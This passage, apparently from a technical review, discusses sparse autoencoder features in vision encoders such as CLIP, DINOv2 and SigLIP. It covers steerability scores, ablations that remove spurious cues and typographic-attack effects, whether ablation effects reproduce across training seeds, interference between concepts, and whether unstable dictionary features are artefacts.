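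Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how precisely one can steer CLIP. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on each layer of a ViT-B/32. For each image, CLIP's similarities to 5,000 words give a probability $P(v)$ for every word $v$. The researchers then set one feature to 150 on all patches, which gives new probabilities $\tilde P(v)$. The feature's steerability is

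$$S=\text{average over images of }\sum_v\big(\tilde P(v)-P(v)\big)^2$$

If steering moves all the probability to one word that had almost none before, $S$ is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten such words, $S$ is $10\times0.1^2=0.1$. Joseph and colleagues used 0.1 as the threshold for calling a feature steerable.

Of the 12,000 features sampled from layer 11, 11% (1,322) were steerable. About 100 moved all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon". An "apache" feature spread it over related words, including "aircraft" and "rescue". The score doesn't measure whether the words are related, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would also count as steerable.

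Joseph and colleagues also compared features with CLIP's neurons. Steering a quarter of the features in layer 11 reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering a quarter of the neurons reached about 50. The dictionary reached more words because it has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons. A single neuron was more likely to reach a word than a single feature was.

An activation of 150 may also push the network far outside its normal range. Steerability shows that a direction can change CLIP's output, but not that CLIP uses that direction for ordinary photographs. The 89% of features that failed the test could still matter in combination with others, or their concepts could be missing from the word list.

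### What happens when features are removed

Ablation stays closer to the model's normal operation. Joseph and colleagues used it to remove misleading cues from CLIP, such as blonde hair when classifying gender in photographs of celebrities. They set to zero the features that were more active on average for people with blonde hair. In the best layers, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Ablating neurons chosen in the same way made almost no difference.

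Removing background features helped less in recognising water birds and land birds on misleading backgrounds. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 22.4% to 24.6% in the best layer and didn't change in seven of the twelve layers. When the researchers accepted losses of up to 4% in other groups, the worst group's accuracy reached 36.6%.

The clearest result concerned typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture of something else. Joseph and colleagues found features that became more active when they added text to photographs, then included other features with similar directions. They ablated 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Accuracy under attack rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79% on three test sets, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 percentage points. CLIP must therefore use what these features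 represent when it misreads such pictures. The experiment ablated the features together, so it doesn't show that each one matters.

These interventions need examples with and without the unwanted property. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that needs no labels and steers CLIP's class token using the features most active on each image. With a ViT-L/14, it raised accuracy on all three datasets tested, but by less than with a smaller model.

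### Does a matching feature have the same effect?

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combined the questions of stability and use. The study, published in November 2026, paired features from different training runs by direction, ablated each one separately, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. If $\boldsymbol\delta$ is the change from ablating a feature and $\boldsymbol\delta'$ the change from ablating its partner, the error is

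$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\boldsymbol\delta'-\boldsymbol\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\boldsymbol\delta\|^2}$$

The sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half as large as the original effect. Each row below covers five autoencoders and 640 sampled features:

| Encoder and layer | Features per dictionary | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other runs |
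|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when the second autoencoder had fixed random directions or when Li shuffled the partners among trained features. Chance therefore can't explain why another training run reproduces the effects of some features. For SigLIP, though, most matched pairs failed.

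Similar directions aren't enough to pass, because the features may be active on different patches or with different strengths. Li measures the disagreement at the edited layer by

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two "beak" features have nearly the same direction ($c=0.95$) and equal strength ($r=1$), but their activations overlap only partly ($\rho=0.7$), the disagreement is 0.67. A threshold of 0.25 on this quantity predicted the result of the full test correctly for about 99% of pairs, and it doesn't require running the later layers.

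Splitting doesn't seem to explain most failures. Li also tried to reproduce each feature's contribution with a weighted sum of all the features in the other dictionary. Each of the three settings had 544 to 2,048 pairs whose directions matched poorly, and this worked for at most 11 of them. But the autoencoders were trained on only 4,000 images and activated an average of 76 to 552 features per token, so sparser dictionaries trained on more data might agree more or less than these did.

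### Interference between concepts

Even a reproducible ablation can be hard to interpret when directions overlap. Suppose "white head" and "yellow beak" are both active with strength 1 and their directions have a cosine of 0.2. The embedding then has a component of 1.2 along the beak direction. Removing "white head" reduces that component to 1, which also weakens the signal to any later layer that responds to beaks.

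Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap matters only to the extent that the features are active together. Their measure of effective interference, from September 2026, is

$$I_{ij}=\rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations on those inputs. If "white head" and "yellow beak" have a cosine of 0.2 and are active together in 10% of photographs with an average product of 0.5, their interference is $0.2\times0.1\times0.5=0.01$. "Eagle" and "hawk" might have a cosine of 0.8, but if they are never active together, their interference is zero. So a dictionary with many similar directions for similar species isn't necessarily bad.

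A positive value means the two contributions reinforce each other in the rebuilt embedding, and a negative value means they partly cancel. Neither sign is inherently good or bad for reconstruction. In experiments on a small language model and on images of handwritten digits, more constrained autoencoders reduced the overlap between features that are active together, while those with biases and a separate encoder let reinforcing overlap remain. Costa and Tolooshams didn't test vision-language models, but if the same holds there, some of the overlap between concepts comes from the autoencoder rather than from CLIP.

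### Artefacts or several valid decompositions?

A dictionary may be unstable because its concepts are artefacts of the method, or because the same embeddings have several equally valid decompositions. In the earlier example of white heads that always come with yellow beaks, one run might learn separate features for the head and the beak, while another learns a merged feature and one for the beak alone. If the head and beak directions are at right angles, the stability is 0.85, even though the data could not show that either run is wrong. The impossibility theorem gives reason to expect this kind of ambiguity.

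Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, provide evidence for this explanation. They found that features that fail to recur still lie mostly in subspaces that do, so different runs find much the same subspaces but divide them into different features. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little effect individually. Much of this evidence seems to come from language models, since the unstable features mainly responded to the surface form of text.

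The instability can't come from the embeddings alone, because L1 and TopK autoencoders differ in stability on the same data. Mencattini and colleagues add that, for a given sparsity, the dictionary with the best reconstruction may have features that mix concepts. This error could occur in every run, and the features would then look stable. Comparing seeds wouldn't reveal the error, but labels or edited images might.

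The two explanations probably apply to different features. The most active features are highly stable in SigLIP2, and their ablations carry over between runs, which suggests that they reflect something in the model, even if another way of dividing it would be equally valid. For rare features, there isn't enough evidence to choose between the explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs into a more stable dictionary without losing explained variance, which may help. Discarding every feature that doesn't recur would be a mistake, because it could remove real but rare concepts, such as yaks, along with the noise.
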